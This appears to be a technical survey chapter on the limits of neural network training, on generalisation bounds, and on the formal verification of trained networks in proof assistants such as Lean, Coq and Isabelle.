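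All these results concern worst-case data and networks of limited size. With about as many ReLU units as samples, an exact fit is easy to construct. We choose a direction v along which no two samples have the same value of v·x, sort the samples by that value and join their labels with line segments. This fits the samples without any search, but away from them the network's output may be far from the target.

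### Targets that gradient descent cannot learn

Some functions have small networks that compute them exactly, but gradient descent cannot find those networks. The standard example is parity. The input is a string of n bits, and the output is 1 if an unknown subset of the positions contains an odd number of ones, and 0 otherwise. If the subset has k positions, a network with k ReLU units can compute the function by adding up the k bits and applying a zigzag that is 0 at even numbers and 1 at odd ones.

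Training fails because, when n is large, the gradient is practically the same whichever subset is the right one. Assume that the two answers are written as 1 and −1, all inputs are equally likely, and the loss is squared error. The derivative of the loss with respect to a weight then depends on the target f only through the average of f(x)g(x), where g is the derivative of the network's output with respect to that weight. The product of any two different parities averages to zero, so by Bessel's inequality the squares of the averages of f(x)g(x), added up over the parities of all 2ⁿ possible subsets, are at most the mean square of g. For a typical subset, the average is therefore at most about 2^(−n/2) times the root-mean-square size of g. For n = 100, that factor is about 10⁻¹⁵.

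Michael Kearns proved in 1998 that no efficient statistical query algorithm can learn the parities. These algorithms receive only averages over all inputs, each with a small error, and never see individual examples. Furman, Wäldchen and colleagues conclude in *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* (2026) that gradient descent cannot learn ReLU networks of width proportional to n in a polynomial number of steps.

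This conclusion applies to the family of parities as a whole, since for any single parity we could start training at the right weights. It also depends on the small error in the averages, because exact arithmetic would preserve even tiny differences between gradients. Slightly more than n random examples usually determine the subset, and a program can find it by solving linear equations modulo 2, so the difficulty doesn't come from a lack of data.

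### When depth helps too much

Malach, Yehudai and colleagues (2021), in *The Connection Between Approximation, Depth Separation and Learnability in Neural Networks*, linked such failures to depth separation. They considered targets with values 1 and −1 and a loss that equals 1 for a network that always outputs 0. A class of networks "weakly approximates" a target if some network in the class has a loss of at most 1 minus one over a polynomial, which is barely better than guessing.

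Their theorem concerns targets that no network with two hidden layers weakly approximates, even at more than polynomial width. When a network of any depth is trained on such a target, gradient descent makes almost no progress in polynomially many steps, even if the network can represent the target exactly.

The proof starts from the derivative g of the deep network's output with respect to one of its weights. With standard starting weights, g has a limited slope as a function of the input, and a wide network with two hidden layers can approximate every such function. If g were noticeably correlated with the target, the approximating network would be too, and it would predict the target better than guessing. By assumption no such network exists, so every component of the gradient is tiny. The training step therefore barely changes the weights, and the same argument applies to the next step.

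Malach and colleagues base their main example on Telgarsky's zigzag. The target f alternates between 1 and −1 on intervals of length 2⁻ⁿ, and a network with about n layers can represent it. If g has slope at most G, the integrals of f(x)g(x) over two neighbouring intervals almost cancel, and the average of f(x)g(x) is at most G/2ⁿ⁺¹. For n = 40, this is less than 5 × 10⁻¹³ times G. They point out that enlarging the gradient artificially would not help in practice, because finite-precision arithmetic cannot distinguish such a gradient from zero.

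Another of their targets separates networks with one hidden layer from networks with two. It takes two strings of n bits, x and z, counts the positions in an unknown subset where both have a 1, and outputs the parity of the count. A network with two hidden layers can compute this. Units of the form relu(xᵢ + zᵢ − 1) in the first layer detect the positions where both bits are 1, and the second layer applies a zigzag function to the sum over the subset to get its parity. If the subset contains a fixed fraction of the positions, no network of polynomial size with one hidden layer does noticeably better than guessing. No efficient statistical query algorithm can learn the family of targets formed by varying the subset, either.

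The theorem about gradient descent holds only under narrow conditions. The number of inputs is fixed, the inputs are uniform on a cube, the activation function is differentiable (which excludes ReLU), and each step uses the exact gradient over all possible inputs. Real training estimates the gradient from a few examples at a time, and the difference can matter. Abbe and Sandon showed that training on single examples can simulate any efficient learning algorithm, given a suitably designed network.

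The theorem also does not cover the best-known separations between one and two hidden layers, because networks with one hidden layer seem to weakly approximate the targets of Eldan and Shamir and of Daniely. It does not cover the sine function of Bortolotto and colleagues either, since networks with two hidden layers approximate it closely. Depth separation therefore does not always prevent learning, but a target that shallow networks cannot even weakly approximate is a poor reason to train deep ones.

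### A separation that survives training

Safran and Lee (2021), in *Optimization-Based Separations for Neural Networks*, proved that training can exploit a milder separation. Their target function is 1 inside a ball of radius λ, where λ is between 1 and 2, and 0 outside it. They compare an ordinary network with one hidden layer to one that also clips its output to the range from 0 to 1.

For a certain distribution of inputs, every ordinary network with one hidden layer has a mean squared error of at least c/d⁴, for some constant c, unless its width is exponential in the number of inputs d. No training method can avoid this, because no accurate network of this kind exists at moderate width. With clipping, gradient descent reaches any error ε with high probability, and the width, the number of examples and the number of steps grow only polynomially in d and 1/ε.

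Clipping helps because the sum of the hidden units no longer has to jump at the surface of the ball. It only has to be at least 1 inside and at most 0 outside, except near the surface. Training is also simpler than usual, since Safran and Lee leave the hidden weights at their random starting values and train only the output weights. They proved first that random hidden units almost always allow good output weights, and then that gradient descent gets close enough to those weights. The second proof is difficult because clipping makes the loss non-convex.

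The proof requires that the distribution of inputs look the same in every direction, and the network suits this particular target. The theorem also requires at least 12,000⁴ hidden units, about 2 × 10¹⁶, and more than 10⁵² examples. Safran and Lee did not try to reduce these numbers, which are sufficient but probably much larger than necessary.

### A landscape without bad minima

Gradient descent adjusts a network's weights in small steps that reduce the loss. The obvious way for it to fail is to get stuck at a local minimum, where every small step increases the loss even though other weights would give a lower one. Furman and colleagues show that learning can be hard even when local minima are not the obstacle.

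In a tree tensor network, each node combines the vectors from the nodes below it using a table of trainable weights, and its output is linear in each of those vectors. The circuits in the Isabelle theorem of Bentkamp and colleagues have a similar tree shape, but merge vectors by a fixed entry-by-entry product. A tree tensor network can compute the parity of n bits with a 2 × 2 × 2 table at each of n − 1 nodes. Parity functions are hard for gradient descent to learn, so it cannot learn every target in this class efficiently.

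Two theorems checked in Lean describe the loss landscape. They assume that some setting of the weights represents the target exactly and that the loss is the squared error averaged over all inputs.

- Every local minimum whose weights have minimum norm is a global minimum with zero loss. Minimum norm means that no other weights with a smaller sum of squares compute the same function.
- Wherever the gradient is zero but the loss is not minimal, some node's table has less than full rank. Part of the network's capacity is then idle.

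The second theorem allows saddle points, where the gradient is zero but the loss falls along some path. Furman and colleagues examine one for parity, in which every entry of every table is 1/2 and the network gives both answers equal weight on every input. To reduce the loss from there, the weights must change at the root and at all n/2 lowest nodes together, because an incomplete set of bits gives no information about the parity. Within a small distance r of this point, the loss can therefore fall by at most a constant times r^(n/2 + 1). For n = 64, halving r divides this bound by 2³³, or about 8.6 billion.

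They suggest that such flat saddles make some targets hard to learn. This is plausible, but they have not proved that gradient descent comes near this saddle or shown how long it would stay there.

AI models wrote the Lean proofs, and Furman and colleagues reviewed the two formal statements. The formalization exposed a gap in the paper proof for the case where the target is zero everywhere, and they repaired it. The hardness result and the analysis of the parity saddle are proved only on paper. Both formal theorems are about the loss landscape and neither refers to the steps of gradient descent, so Lean has not checked any claim about how training proceeds.

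### What trained networks use

Qi, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Expressivity Saturation*, measured the gap between what ordinary ReLU networks can represent and what training finds. They trained networks with three hidden layers of equal width on piecewise linear functions of one input, trying widths from 2 to 64 with three random starts each. A run succeeded if the error was at most 0.02 at every point of a dense grid.

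The results are compared with a lower bound of two to seven units, which may not be attainable. A better comparison is a network that certainly exists. A continuous function with Q straight pieces needs at most Q ReLU units in the first layer, and the other two layers can copy the first layer's outputs, because ReLU leaves non-negative numbers unchanged. The same architecture therefore needs at most 3Q units.

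| Straight pieces in the target | Units in the explicit network | Fewest units with successful training |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 12 | 108 |
| 8 | 24 | 150 |
| 12 | 36 | 138 |
| 16 | 48 | 144 |
| 24 | 72 | none, up to 192 |
| 32 | 96 | none, up to 192 |

For 24 and 32 pieces, no network size tested met the criterion for success, even though exact solutions existed well within the range of sizes. These results come from one training recipe, and longer or different training might do better.

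In a second experiment, Qi and colleagues gave random labels to random points in a square and counted the regions on which the network is linear. The network had three hidden layers of 32 units and began with about 1,150 regions. After 10,000 passes through the data, it had about 3,900 regions when trained on 500 points but only 68 when trained on 10,000. The network trained on 10,000 points also failed to form a useful boundary between the two classes.

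They call this drop expressivity saturation. It is weaker evidence of a failed search than the experiment with one input. Random labels have no pattern, so there may be no setting of the network's roughly 2,250 weights and biases that fits 10,000 of them well.

### What proof assistants have checked about training

The calculation of the gradient is the most thoroughly verified part of training. In 2017 Daniel Selsam, Percy Liang and David Dill built Certigrad, a machine learning system in Lean for models that include random choices. They proved that its gradient estimates are unbiased, meaning they equal the true gradient on average.

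George and colleagues proved in TorchLean that backpropagation, the usual way to compute gradients, is correct for a general class of programs. Backpropagation represents the network as a graph of simple operations and works backwards from the output. Each operation multiplies the derivative it receives by its own local derivative, and a value that feeds several operations collects the sum of their contributions. The theorem states that

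backprop(G, x, s) = (D⟦G⟧(x))ᵀ s,

where ⟦G⟧ is the function that the graph G computes, D its derivative at the input x, and s the derivative of the loss with respect to the output. Trainable weights count as inputs here.

The theorem assumes exact real arithmetic, a graph whose shapes all match, and a correct derivative rule for every operation. ReLU has no derivative at 0, so a separate version of the theorem, with extra conditions, covers graphs that contain ReLU.

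Training can fail even with a correct gradient. The correct gradient is zero for the three ReLU units that are off at every sample, and for parity it contains almost no information about the right subset.

Formal proofs of convergence cover much simpler procedures. Bryant and colleagues cite CertRL, which verifies value iteration and policy iteration, two methods for computing the best strategy in a fully known environment. Furman and colleagues mention formal convergence results for Hopfield networks, but convergence there usually means the units' states settle while the weights stay fixed.

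The perceptron is a single threshold unit. Its training starts with weights w = 0 and adds yx to them whenever the unit misclassifies an input x with label y = ±1. In 2017 Charlie Murphy, Patrick Gray and Gordon Stewart verified in Coq that this procedure converges if some weights classify every example correctly.

In the classical argument, some vector u of length 1 satisfies y(u·x) ≥ γ > 0 for every example, and no example is longer than R. Each correction raises w·u by at least γ and |w|² by at most R². After k corrections, kγ ≤ w·u ≤ |w| ≤ R√k, so k is at most (R/γ)².

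If good weights exist for a single threshold unit, training finds them. Blum and Rivest proved that, unless P = NP, no efficient method can do the same for a network of three units on every set of examples.

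## Does expressiveness say anything about unseen inputs?

Even if a network fits every training example, the universal approximation theorem gives no reason to expect good answers on other inputs. The theorem guarantees that there are networks that fit the same examples and give wrong answers elsewhere, just as it does for networks that give correct ones.

### Two networks for the same data

Take a finite training set and a continuous function f that gives the right answer everywhere. Let dist(x) be the distance from x to the nearest training input, choose a small number r > 0, and define

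g(x) = f(x) + min(1, dist(x)/r).

The function g equals f at every training input, where the distance is 0, and exceeds f by exactly 1 at every point further than r from all training inputs. Distance is continuous, so g is continuous and the theorem applies to both functions. For every ε > 0 there is a network within ε of f and another within ε of g. Both networks fit the training data to within ε, but the second is wrong by at least 1 − ε at every point further than r from the data.

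With 100 training inputs between 0 and 1 and r = 0.0001, g is wrong by 1 on at least 98% of the interval. We could also add any other continuous function that is zero at the training inputs, so the second network can output almost anything between them. Constructive proofs don't change this, because the recipe of Bryant and colleagues works for g as well as for f, although g is steeper and needs more units.

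A limit on the number of units would exclude some of these bad functions, but practical networks are large enough to represent many of them. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, proved that a ReLU network with one hidden layer and 2n + d weights can produce any outputs on n different inputs of d numbers each. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images, and in their experiments each image has 2,352 numbers. If no two images are identical, a network with 122,352 weights can therefore label every training image correctly and every test image wrongly. The networks they trained on CIFAR-10 have more than a million weights.

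### When no sample is large enough

In learning theory, this flexibility is measured by the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs to which a class of classifiers can assign yes-or-no labels in every possible way. Networks with one hidden layer of unlimited width have infinite VC dimension. For any finite set of inputs labelled 0 or 1, there is a continuous function that matches the labels, and a wide enough network approximates it to within 1/4. Answering "yes" wherever the network's output exceeds 1/2 then reproduces every label.

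*Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) explains that a class has a finite VC dimension if and only if some sample size guarantees a small gap between training error and true error, whatever the distribution of the data. Universal approximation therefore rules out such a guarantee for the class of networks of all widths, though learning may still go well for particular distributions.

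Hirata (2025), in *No-free-lunch theorem for machine learning*, proved a related limit in Isabelle/HOL. For every learning method and every sample size m, if there are more than 2m possible inputs, some distribution has these two properties:

- Some predictor is always right.
- With probability at least 1/7, the method learns a predictor from m random examples that is wrong on more than 1/8 of future inputs.

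The textbook argument picks 2m inputs, makes them equally likely and labels them by coin tosses. The method is trained on at most m of them and can only guess the labels of the rest, so on average it is wrong on at least a quarter of all 2m inputs. Its average error must therefore be at least 1/4 for some fixed labelling. Let p be the probability that its error on that labelling exceeds 1/8. The average error is at most p + (1 − p)/8, so p must be at least 1/7.

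Some ReLU network computes the perfect predictor for those 2m inputs, so a lack of expressiveness does not cause the failure. Hirata's formal statement covers every measurable function from samples to predictors, which includes every deterministic method of training a network.

Labels in real data are not random. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) argues that the practical relevance of no-free-lunch theorems depends on how well real problems match a learner's preferences, and that a preference for simple labellings is enough when the data are simple. The match and the simplicity of the data are both assumptions about the world, and a theorem about what networks can represent does not prove either.

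### Training on random labels

Zhang and colleagues tested whether ordinary training can make use of this flexibility. They trained standard networks on CIFAR-10 twice, once with the true labels and once with labels drawn at random, and did not adjust the training settings for the second run. These are the accuracies without regularisation, the usual measures against overfitting:

| Network | Training, true labels | Test, true labels | Training, random labels | Test, random labels |
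|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception (convolutional) | 100% | 85.75% | 100% | 9.78% |
| AlexNet (convolutional) | 100% | 76.07% | 99.82% | 9.86% |
| Three hidden layers of 512 units | 100% | 52.39% | 100% | 10.48% |
| One hidden layer of 512 units | 100% | 50.51% | 99.34% | 10.61% |

Guessing gives 10%. Random labels lengthened training only by a small constant factor, and the networks also fitted images made of random pixels. On ImageNet, with about 1.28 million training images in 1,000 classes, a larger network learned 95.20% of the random labels and got 0.11% of the test images right. (The networks of Qi and colleagues that failed on random labels were far smaller.)

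In each row, both runs share the architecture, the number of weights and the training program, so none of these alone can explain why the small Inception network reaches 86% test accuracy in one run and 10% in the other. Expressiveness also cannot explain the differences between rows. All four networks fit the true training labels perfectly, but the one with a single hidden layer, the kind in the universal approximation theorem, misclassifies half of the test images.

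Regularisation isn't the main reason for good test results either. Small Inception reached 89.05% test accuracy when trained with weight decay, which penalises large weights, and randomly cropped images. Without either, its accuracy was only about three points lower.

### Why large networks generalise all the same

The classical explanation of good results on new data is that the class of models is small, or that the learning method gives up some accuracy on the training data for a simpler model. Neither explanation applies to a huge network that fits its training data perfectly. Sterkenburg and colleagues point out that if 5% of all labels are randomly wrong, no classifier has an error rate below 5%, so a network with no training errors has an error rate at least 5 percentage points higher on new data than on its training data, however large the training set. No theorem can therefore show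 that this gap shrinks to zero.

Many researchers now try to explain performance on unseen inputs by studying which of the networks that fit the data training reaches. Zhang and colleagues identified the solution for linear models. Gradient descent from zero weights only adds multiples of training inputs to the weights, and exactly one perfect fit has that form, the one with the smallest norm. But the norm predicts test error badly. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, preprocessing the images cut the test error from 1.2% to 0.6%, while the norm of the solution rose from about 220 to 390.

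Sterkenburg and colleagues object to calling such preferences a form of Occam's razor. The classical theorems connect good generalisation with the capacity of a whole class of models, but the researchers know of no theorem that connects it with the simplicity of a single model. That simplicity also depends on the language used to describe the model. A bias towards "simple" networks therefore explains success only if we also assume that such networks suit the task.

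In *Deep lifts*, Madhow and Wang (2026) state an assumption of this kind and prove what follows from it. They choose the weights of a ReLU network of width W and depth D (counting hidden layers) uniformly at random from all settings that fit the training data to within a tolerance τ, instead of using gradient descent. They assume that a much smaller network, of width w and depth d, is within τ/2 of the target everywhere.

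The proof compares two volumes in the space of weights. A network that is wrong on a fraction t of inputs fits n independent examples with probability at most (1 − t)ⁿ. For t = 0.1 and n = 1,000 this is about 10⁻⁴⁶, so bad networks that fit the examples occupy very little volume. Good networks occupy more, because there are many ways to place the small network inside the large one. We switch off the unused units with negative biases, and the weights on their outputs can then have any value. This restricts only about wW of the W² weights in a layer, or 1% if w = 10 and W = 1,000. The restricted weights must still be able to vary slightly, since an exact copy of the small network would have zero volume. Comparing the volumes shows that, with high probability, the fraction of new inputs on which the chosen network misses the tolerance is of order wdWD/n, up to logarithmic factors.

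Expressiveness matters for unseen inputs here because the proof needs a small network, and an approximation theorem that limits network size can guarantee that one exists. Madhow and Wang use this approach to derive rates for smooth functions and for a version of Barron's class. Universal approximation without a limit on size is not enough. The training data cannot confirm the assumption either, for the reason given in the opening argument.

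The bound is uninformative for real networks. For the network with three hidden layers of 512 units and the 50,000 images of CIFAR-10, the general formula for regression gives an upper bound of about 23 on the probability of an error, even with its unspecified constant set to 1. This assumes that two layers of ten units could explain the data, that weights and pixel values are at most 1, and that τ = 0.01. Wrong labels weaken the result further, because if a fraction ε of the labels is wrong, the bound is of order Wε. For W = 512, this exceeds 1 once more than about one label in 500 is wrong. Madhow and Wang acknowledge that nobody could run their learner in practice, but their theorem is valuable because it shows that the architecture alone can favour good networks.

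### Counting errors on fresh data

A generalisation bound limits, with a stated probability, the gap between a network's error rate on a sample and its error rate on new data from the same distribution. It does not explain why the network works.

The simplest bound uses fresh test items. If a network is fixed before anyone looks at m independent test items, Hoeffding's inequality states that its observed and true error rates differ by more than ε with probability at most

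2e^(−2ε²m).

For m = 10,000, this is 5% when ε = 0.0136. If the network gets 300 of the 10,000 items wrong, we can be 95% confident that its true error rate is between 1.6% and 4.4%. The number of weights does not appear in the formula. Halving ε takes four times as many items.

Using the same items to choose a network weakens the bound. If we test 1,000 networks and keep the best, any of them might have scored well by chance, so we multiply the probability of failure by 1,000. To keep the same confidence, the margin has to grow from 1.4 to 2.3 percentage points.

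Training is a choice of this kind from all possible settings of the weights. With N settings and n training examples, the margin at 95% confidence becomes

ε = √((ln N + ln 40)/(2n)).

The small Inception network has 1,649,402 weights. Even if each weight could take only two values, ε would be about 3.4 for 50,000 training images. Since an error rate is never above 1, that bound is vacuous.

### Bounds that proof assistants have checked

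In 2019 Bagnall and Stewart, in *Certifying the True Error*, proved both kinds of bound in Coq and applied them to actual networks. Their system, MLCERT, imports networks trained with TensorFlow, a standard machine learning library. The two networks in their experiment recognise handwritten digits with one hidden layer of only ten ReLU units. They had 240,000 training images and 40,000 test images, and they chose a very high confidence, 1 − 10⁻⁹:

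| Precision of the weights | Training accuracy | Guarantee from training data | Test accuracy | Guarantee from test data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 bits | 92.5% | 77% | 92.6% | 91% |
| 16 bits | 95.8% | 53% | 95.7% | 94% |

All four guarantees are informative, since guessing would give about 10% accuracy. The guarantee from training data is better for the less accurate network because its weights take up 15,944 bits instead of 127,104, which leaves far fewer possible networks. How tight the guarantee from test data is depends only on the number of test images, so it would be just as tight for a network with a billion weights.

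The Coq theorem treats training as an arbitrary function from training sets to weights, so an error in TensorFlow cannot invalidate it. But Coq has checked only the formula for the margin. Unverified scripts counted the correct answers, and the proof relies on axioms for two textbook inequalities and some facts about vectors and floating-point numbers. The theorem also assumes that the examples are drawn independently from one distribution.

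A class with infinitely many members needs another measure of size. Sonoda, Kasaura and colleagues (2025), in *Lean Formalization of Generalization Error Bound by Rademacher Complexity*, proved the standard bound of this kind in Lean. To find the Rademacher complexity of a class, label n inputs with 1 and −1 at random, and find the function h in the class for which the average of label times h(x) is largest. The complexity R is the expected value of that largest average. In the usual version for two labels, with probability at least 1 − δ, every classifier in the class satisfies

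true error ≤ training error + R + √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)).

R measures how well the class fits random labels, which is close to what Zhang and colleagues tested. For networks like theirs, R is about 1 and the bound is vacuous. Sonoda and colleagues bound R only for linear predictors. If the weights have norm at most B and the inputs have norm at most ρ, R is at most Bρ/√n, which is small for large n. For the theorem to be useful for a class of networks with limited weights, that class would need its own small bound on R.

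Zhang, Lee and Liu (2026), in *AI4SLT*, built a much larger Lean library for such arguments, writing about 30,000 lines with Claude Code in roughly 500 hours of supervised work. The library supports proofs that bound the error only for functions close to the best one in the class, rather than for the whole class at once. For linear regression with k coefficients and n examples, this improves the guaranteed excess error from the order of √(k/n) to k/n. With ten coefficients and 100,000 examples, that is a drop from 0.01 to 0.0001, ignoring constant factors. The paper applies the library only to linear regression and a version that limits the sum of the absolute coefficients, so the library does not yet give a numerical error bound for any neural network. It does contain Dudley's entropy integral, a standard tool for bounding the complexity of network classes.

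The other recent Lean results on learning are no closer to describing a trained network. Li and colleagues study abstract classes, and their learner may be too inefficient to run. Wei and colleagues formalised theorems about what happens as the sample size tends to infinity.

Researchers have proved better bounds for large networks with pen and paper. According to *Progress in Self-Certified Neural Networks* (2021), the first informative bounds for networks with more weights than training examples came from PAC-Bayes theory. These bounds apply to a network whose weights are drawn at random from a learned distribution, not to one fixed set of weights. *Bound to Disagree* (2026) still describes bounds for deep models as typically vacuous, impossible to compute or restricted to special classes.

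*Bound to Disagree* avoids this problem by using a second model that has a good error bound. Where the two models agree, the large network is wrong only if the second model is wrong too. If the second model errs on at most 5% of inputs and the two disagree on at most 3%, the large network errs on at most 8%. Measuring the disagreement requires fresh inputs but no labels. The argument is simple enough to formalise, though a formal version would also need the second model's bound.

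### Shifts, attacks and rare failures

All these bounds assume that future inputs come from the same distribution as the sample. Bagnall and Stewart note that theirs do not cover drift in the data, poisoned training examples or interference with the sampling. Suppose a network has a 3% error rate and a tenth of its future inputs come from a new source. If it gets all of those wrong and its error rate on the rest stays at 3%, its overall error rate rises to 12.7%. Tests on the old data cannot rule this out, because the function g from the start of this section may be correct on all the old data and wrong on everything else.

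A bound on the error rate limits how often the network is wrong on random inputs, but an attacker needs only one input that the network gets wrong and can search for it. Protecting against inputs chosen this way requires a guarantee for every input in a region.

Even a properly drawn random sample can miss rare failures. If a network makes no mistakes on 10,000 fresh inputs, its true error rate may still be as high as 0.03% at 95% confidence, or 300 mistakes per million inputs. An error rate also counts all mistakes equally, whether they are harmless or disastrous. To show with the same confidence that a particular failure occurs less than once in a million inputs, a tester needs about three million fresh inputs without any such failure.

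## What can be proved about one trained network?

Random tests can miss rare bad inputs. Ruling them out requires a proof that the network, with its actual weights, has a given property for every input in a stated region. One such property is robustness, which means that the network's answer is the same throughout the region. A robustness certificate is data that a checker can use to confirm this.

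For a single unit, the proof takes one multiplication. Brucker and Stell (2026), in *Formalizing Neural Networks*, describe an Isabelle library that imports trained networks, and one of their example files stores just three numbers. After rounding, they define the weighted sum

s = 2.274 − 4.732x₁ − 4.611x₂.

The sum s is positive at (0, 0) and negative at (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), and it is at least 2.274 away from zero at all four corners. If each input is off by up to r, s changes by at most (4.732 + 4.611)r = 9.343r. With r = 0.24 the change is at most 2.243, which is less than 2.274, so s keeps its sign throughout a box around each corner.

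Hidden layers make the calculation harder, because a ReLU unit may switch on or off inside the region.

### From intervals to linear bounds

Interval bound propagation gives ranges that are too wide when several units depend on the same input, as with the triangular bump. A smaller example is relu(x) − relu(x), which is always 0. For x between 0 and 1, each unit ranges from 0 to 1, so the method gives the difference a range from −1 to 1 and cannot prove that the output stays below 1/2.

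Linear bounds keep x in the formula. Between 0 and 1, relu(x) equals x, and x − x is 0. The case of x between −1 and 1 is harder, because the units are off for half of the region. If a unit's input z ranges from a negative number l to a positive number u, then

αz ≤ relu(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

for every slope α from 0 to 1. Here l = −1 and u = 1, so relu(x) lies between αx and (x + 1)/2. With α = 1/2, the difference of the two units is at most (x + 1)/2 − x/2 = 1/2, and by the same argument it is at least −1/2. This range is half as wide as the one from intervals, but still not exact.

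Splitting the region at 0 solves the problem. From −1 to 0 both units are off, and from 0 to 1 both equal x, so the bounds are exactly 0 on each piece. A branch-and-bound program automates this by bounding the output on each piece and splitting the piece further if the bounds are too loose to decide whether the property holds. In the worst case, n units that can switch inside the region lead to 2ⁿ pieces.

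The leading program of this kind is α,β-CROWN. It improves the slopes α by gradient ascent, runs on graphics processors and uses information from each split to tighten the bounds (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*).

### Untrusted solvers and small checkers

Every slope α between 0 and 1 gives a valid bound, and a bad choice only makes the bound looser. A checker can therefore accept slopes from any source and recompute the bounds itself. Nobody has to trust the program that searches for good slopes and splits, which may be large and complicated.

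Linear inequalities allow the same division of labour. Suppose we want to know whether the triangular bump relu(x) − 2 relu(x − 1) + relu(x − 2) ever reaches 1.1 between x = 1 and x = 2. Its output there is 2 − x, so reaching 1.1 would require x ≤ 0.9. But x is at least 1, so −x ≤ −1. Adding the two inequalities gives 0 ≤ −0.1, which is false, so the bump never reaches 1.1 in this interval. The certificate is the pair of multipliers (1, 1). In general, a certificate is a list of non-negative multipliers, one for each inequality, such that adding the multiplied inequalities cancels the unknowns and leaves a false statement about numbers.

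*Proof-Carrying Verification for ReLU Networks via Rational Certificates* (2025) proves that at most d + 1 multipliers need to be non-zero when there are d unknowns. The example has one unknown and uses two non-zero multipliers. *Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification* (2025) shows that the time to check such a certificate grows in proportion to the number of non-zero coefficients and the length of the fractions. Both papers use exact fractions, so rounding in the solver cannot make a wrong certificate pass.

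A proof for the whole region needs a certificate for every piece and a check that the pieces cover the region. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) reports that such proofs tend to be extremely large. Its method removes lemmas that the solver stored but never needed, which adds 7% to 20% to the solver's running time. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) reports that producing proofs also slows solvers down, because they have to switch off some optimisations. It proposes proving the property for a simplified network, and separately proving that the simplified network covers everything the original can do.

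Better engineering probably cannot keep all certificates short. A ReLU network can encode a logical formula so that an unsafe input exists exactly when some assignment makes the formula true. An unsafe input is a short proof that the network is unsafe. But if every safe network also had a short certificate, every unsatisfiable formula would have a short proof that it is unsatisfiable, and most complexity theorists believe this is false.

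One can also try to prove the verifier itself correct. Davis, Sha and colleagues (2026) did this in *Proving Termination and Correctness of the Partitioning Engine* for the central part of the verifier VERAPAK, the algorithm that divides up the input region. They modelled this algorithm in Dafny, a programming language with built-in support for proofs, and proved that it terminates and is correct. The proof does not cover the interchangeable routines that decide each piece.

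### Trained networks in Isabelle and Rocq

Brucker and Stell started from a problem with industrial safety and security standards. At the highest level of assurance, these standards require a formal specification, and the usual methods of meeting the standards assume human-readable program code, which a trained network does not have.

Their Isabelle library contains two models of feedforward networks. One is a graph of individual units, as in textbooks, and the other is a sequence of layers, as in machine learning software. The layered model has two versions. They recommend the version with lists for verifying a particular network, because Isabelle can execute it. The version with matrices suits proofs about networks in general. They proved that the models agree wherever both apply, so a user can choose whichever is more convenient.

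The import works with TensorFlow.js, a machine learning library for web browsers. It reads the stored 32-bit weights and turns them into real numbers in Isabelle. A theorem about the imported network therefore uses the trained weights but assumes exact arithmetic. No proof covers the import program, so a user has to trust it to read the file correctly.

The library also covers Lipschitz continuity, which gives a simple robustness certificate. If every score has Lipschitz constant L and the winning score leads by m, no change to the input smaller than m/(2L) can alter the label. Multiplying the layers' Lipschitz constants gives a valid L, though usually one far larger than necessary. The library's worked examples, a "compass" and a classifier of lines, are small.

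Aleksandrov and Völlinger's Rocq library of piecewise affine activation functions is useful for verification because a network built from such functions is a weighted sum on each piece, so questions about it become linear inequalities. George and colleagues also cite a formally verified converter for bringing networks into Rocq, which Gummersbach, Völlinger and Aleksandrov published in 2025.

### TorchLean's shared graph

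A network usually passes through several programs between training and verification, and each conversion can change the function the network computes. For example, a bias may be added along the wrong axis, or a language model's attention mask may fail to block later words. The converted network can still run and produce plausible outputs. A robustness certificate may then be valid for the converted network but not apply to the one that was trained.

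George and colleagues designed TorchLean to reduce this risk. A user defines the network once, and TorchLean translates it into a graph in which every node names an operation and the shape of its result. The same graph can run on real numbers, Float32 numbers, intervals or linear bounds. For a core set of operations, Lean has checked that if the inputs lie in the given ranges, the output lies in the computed range. Since the graph has no loops, this guarantee extends node by node to the network's output.

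Lean has also checked that the translation preserves the output for a restricted class of programs, but not for everything a user can write in TorchLean. According to the documentation by George and colleagues, when a network is imported from Python, the checks apply to the imported graph and do not prove that the graph matches the Python program.

The network with the largest certified share of test images in the paper is very simple. It classifies images of handwritten digits from 64 numbers and has no hidden layer, so each of its ten scores is a weighted sum. It labels 349 of 360 test images correctly. For 318 of the 360, or 88%, the checker confirmed that changing each number by up to 0.02 cannot alter the label. This took 0.032 milliseconds per image on average.

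A linear classifier like this one can be tested exactly, because the lead of class y over class j shrinks by at most 0.02 times the sum of |w_y,i − w_j,i| over the 64 inputs, and some permitted change shrinks it by that full amount. A test that bounds each score separately is weaker, because it assumes that both scores can take their worst values under the same change.

The certificates cover small boxes around particular images. If each of the 64 numbers runs from 0 to 1, the 318 boxes fill about 10⁻⁸⁷ of the input space. Most of the remaining inputs are not digits, but new digits will also lie outside the boxes. The check is fast enough to repeat for every new image. Passing would show that the image's label is stable, but not that it is correct.

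Networks with hidden layers are harder. George and colleagues tried 30 robustness problems for fully connected networks trained on the larger MNIST set:

| Program | Method | Found safe, of 30 | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| TorchLean | Intervals | 0 | 6.05 s |
| TorchLean | Linear bounds | 6 | 22.60 s |
| TorchLean | Linear bounds with adjusted slopes | 6 | 14.21 s |
| Outside solver, ordinary processor | α-CROWN | 13 | 8.39 s |
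| Outside solver, graphics processor | α-CROWN | 13 | 7.67 s |

The seven extra results from the outside solver would count as TorchLean results only after TorchLean's checker accepted the solver's bounds. The remaining robustness properties may still be true, because verification also fails when the bounds are too loose.

### What "Lean-verified" means

George and colleagues describe TorchLean's results in this comparison as "Lean-verified". In the appendix, they distinguish "proved", meaning that there is a Lean theorem, from "checked", meaning that a program written in Lean has accepted some data. The six results are "checked". The program recomputed the bounds with Lean's built-in floating-point numbers, which the kernel cannot reason about, so the run did not produce kernel-checked theorems of the six robustness properties.

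The project's current documentation, which is more carefully worded, describes an accepted certificate as only a report of what the checker did. A guarantee about the network also requires a theorem that the checker is sound, and the theorem's hypotheses must all hold. A Lean proof of the guarantee further requires kernel-checked evidence that the checker accepted this certificate.

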